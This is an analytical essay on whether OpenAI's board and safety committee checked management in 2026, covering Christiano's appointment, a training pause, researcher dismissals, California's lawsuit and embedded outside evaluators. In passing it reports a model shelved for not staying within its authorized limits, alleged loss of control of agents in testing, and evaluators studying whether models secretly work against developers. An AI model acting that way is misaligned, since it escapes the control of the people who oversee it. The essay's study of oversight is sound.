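On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI systems could threaten the people who make them.

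In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

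Christiano's appointment is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI keeps people known for their concern about AI risk off its board. On the day he joined, he published a statement considerably more critical than Toner's 2023 paper, which Altman had tried to remove her over. Christiano also has a full vote on the Foundation's board, so the narrower theory that Altman tolerates safety researchers only as employees no longer fits either.

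*OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company a year after the restructuring, gave a less flattering explanation for the appointment. It noted that the agreement required a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and that OpenAI met this condition with about six weeks to spare. It called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety.

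The condition explains why the board had a seat to fill in 2026, but not why it chose Christiano. The agreement did not require a safety researcher, and another banker or a university president would have satisfied it. Publicity is a better explanation, because a board under attack for carelessness had an obvious reason to want somebody with his reputation, and it might not have chosen him in a quieter year. But a director chosen for the board's image can still vote, and Christiano would be an odd choice if the board wanted to avoid trouble.

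He is one of eleven, however, and nobody outside the board yet knows how he has voted.

### The September pause and the shelved model

Later in September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. In an essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman have since cited this pause as a safety decision that put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. They also propose limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. At the end of the month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

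Critics of the new board had doubted that OpenAI would make a decision like this one, to drop a finished product. It is again unclear who made it. The committee can block a release, and Christiano had joined it less than three weeks before the report, but there is no public evidence that he or the committee forced the decision. Altman and his managers may have decided first, leaving the directors nothing to overrule.

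The directors are not known to have disagreed with Altman in any of these episodes. By the end of 2026 he publicly supported limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted rivals to accept the same restrictions, since the essay argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Either way, these episodes don't show what the board would do if it disagreed with him.

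### Three dismissed researchers

On 8 October three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leaders about their dismissal the week before. They accused the company of firing them because it put its corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also warned that the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

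OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

Both accounts could be accurate. Employees worried about safety may share information they are not allowed to share, and a company may enforce its rules more strictly against people who embarrass it. Judging the dispute would require knowing what the three disclosed, to whom, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who were not raising concerns.

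Management evidently carried out the dismissals, and the committee's view of them is not public. The dismissals matter to the committee's work because the directors depend on employees who are willing to speak. The anonymous hotline that OpenAI announced in 2024 will be of little use if safety researchers conclude, even mistakenly, that people who complain lose their jobs.

### California sues the overseer too

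On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of having "misled and endangered the public". He blamed the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A year earlier he had said his agreement with OpenAI would ensure that safety came first.

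California is suing both OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation. To show how serious the danger is, the complaint quotes the sentence by Christiano, a Foundation director, about an irreversible loss of control, and attributes it to "current and former employees".

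No court has yet tested these allegations. They rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and the state did not list the 2025 agreement among its legal grounds. The complaint's introduction also refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", without separating directors' actions from managers'.

A court order could still do some of what the committee was meant to do. California wants a judge to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.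 Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, so OpenAI's board was not the only one that failed to prevent them. That weakens any argument that the changes of 2023 caused the failure, since a board with Toner and Sutskever on it might also have failed to prevent the attack.

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

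Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the program but judged that it falls short of that promise. For instance, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Still, if the evaluators' unedited findings reach the committee, it will have information about OpenAI's models that did not come from management.

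### Which reading the record favours

| Evidence | Who decided, as far as is known | Reading it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the superalignment team, 2024 | Management | Purge | Some of the research continued elsewhere |
| Safety committee without Altman, 2024 | Board | Professionalization | He had helped to recommend it |
| Two formal requests to delay models | Committee | Professionalization | Length and reasons unknown |
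| Proposal to end nonprofit control, 2024 | Board | Purge | The board withdrew it |
| Safety conditions of October 2025 | Attorneys general and board | Neither clearly | OpenAI agreed under pressure |
| Summers's resignation, 2025 | Summers | Neither | Unrelated to safety |
| Testing failures before the attack, 2026 | Management; committee's knowledge unclear | Purge | Other laboratories had incidents too |
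| Pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Company; committee's part unclear | Professionalization | Outside pressure was intense |
| Christiano's appointment, 2026 | Board | Professionalization | A deadline and a scandal preceded it |
| Dismissal of three researchers, 2026 | Management | Purge, if their account is right | OpenAI says they broke its rules |

The entries under "purge" support the weaker version of that reading, that the board became a less effective check. They don't show that anyone removed directors in 2023 because of their views. The entries under "professionalization" also overstate the support for that reading in places. Its supporters would expect a conventional committee with written powers, but many of them would not have predicted a director like Christiano.

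Most of the decisions that suggest a purge came from management. The board's own decisions look better, apart from its proposal to give up control. This pattern would fit directors who cared about safety but learned about problems late. It would also fit a board that is good at setting up committees but reluctant to interfere in daily work, where most of the danger arose in 2026. The pattern may be partly an illusion, because OpenAI announces appointments and new committees, but there would be no public record of a director ignoring a warning.

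### What outsiders cannot see

Several missing documents could change this assessment:

- The committee's minutes, which would show what the directors knew before July 2026 and what they said about releasing Astra.
- The contract that gives the committee its right of approval, and the board resolution that sets out its authority. OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security".
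- The details of the two formal delays, including which models they affected.
- The agreement on staff and resources. Without employees of its own, the committee has to rely on people who work for Altman to check what Altman's company tells it.
- The evidence behind the dismissal of Balesni, Wang and Korbak.

Taylor's testimony is one of the few clues to how the directors see the Foundation's job. When a lawyer asked Taylor, the Foundation's chairman, at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was only about research staff, and he was right that the company employs the safety researchers. But he did not mention that the agreement of October 2025 requires the Foundation to make sure that the company handles safety properly.
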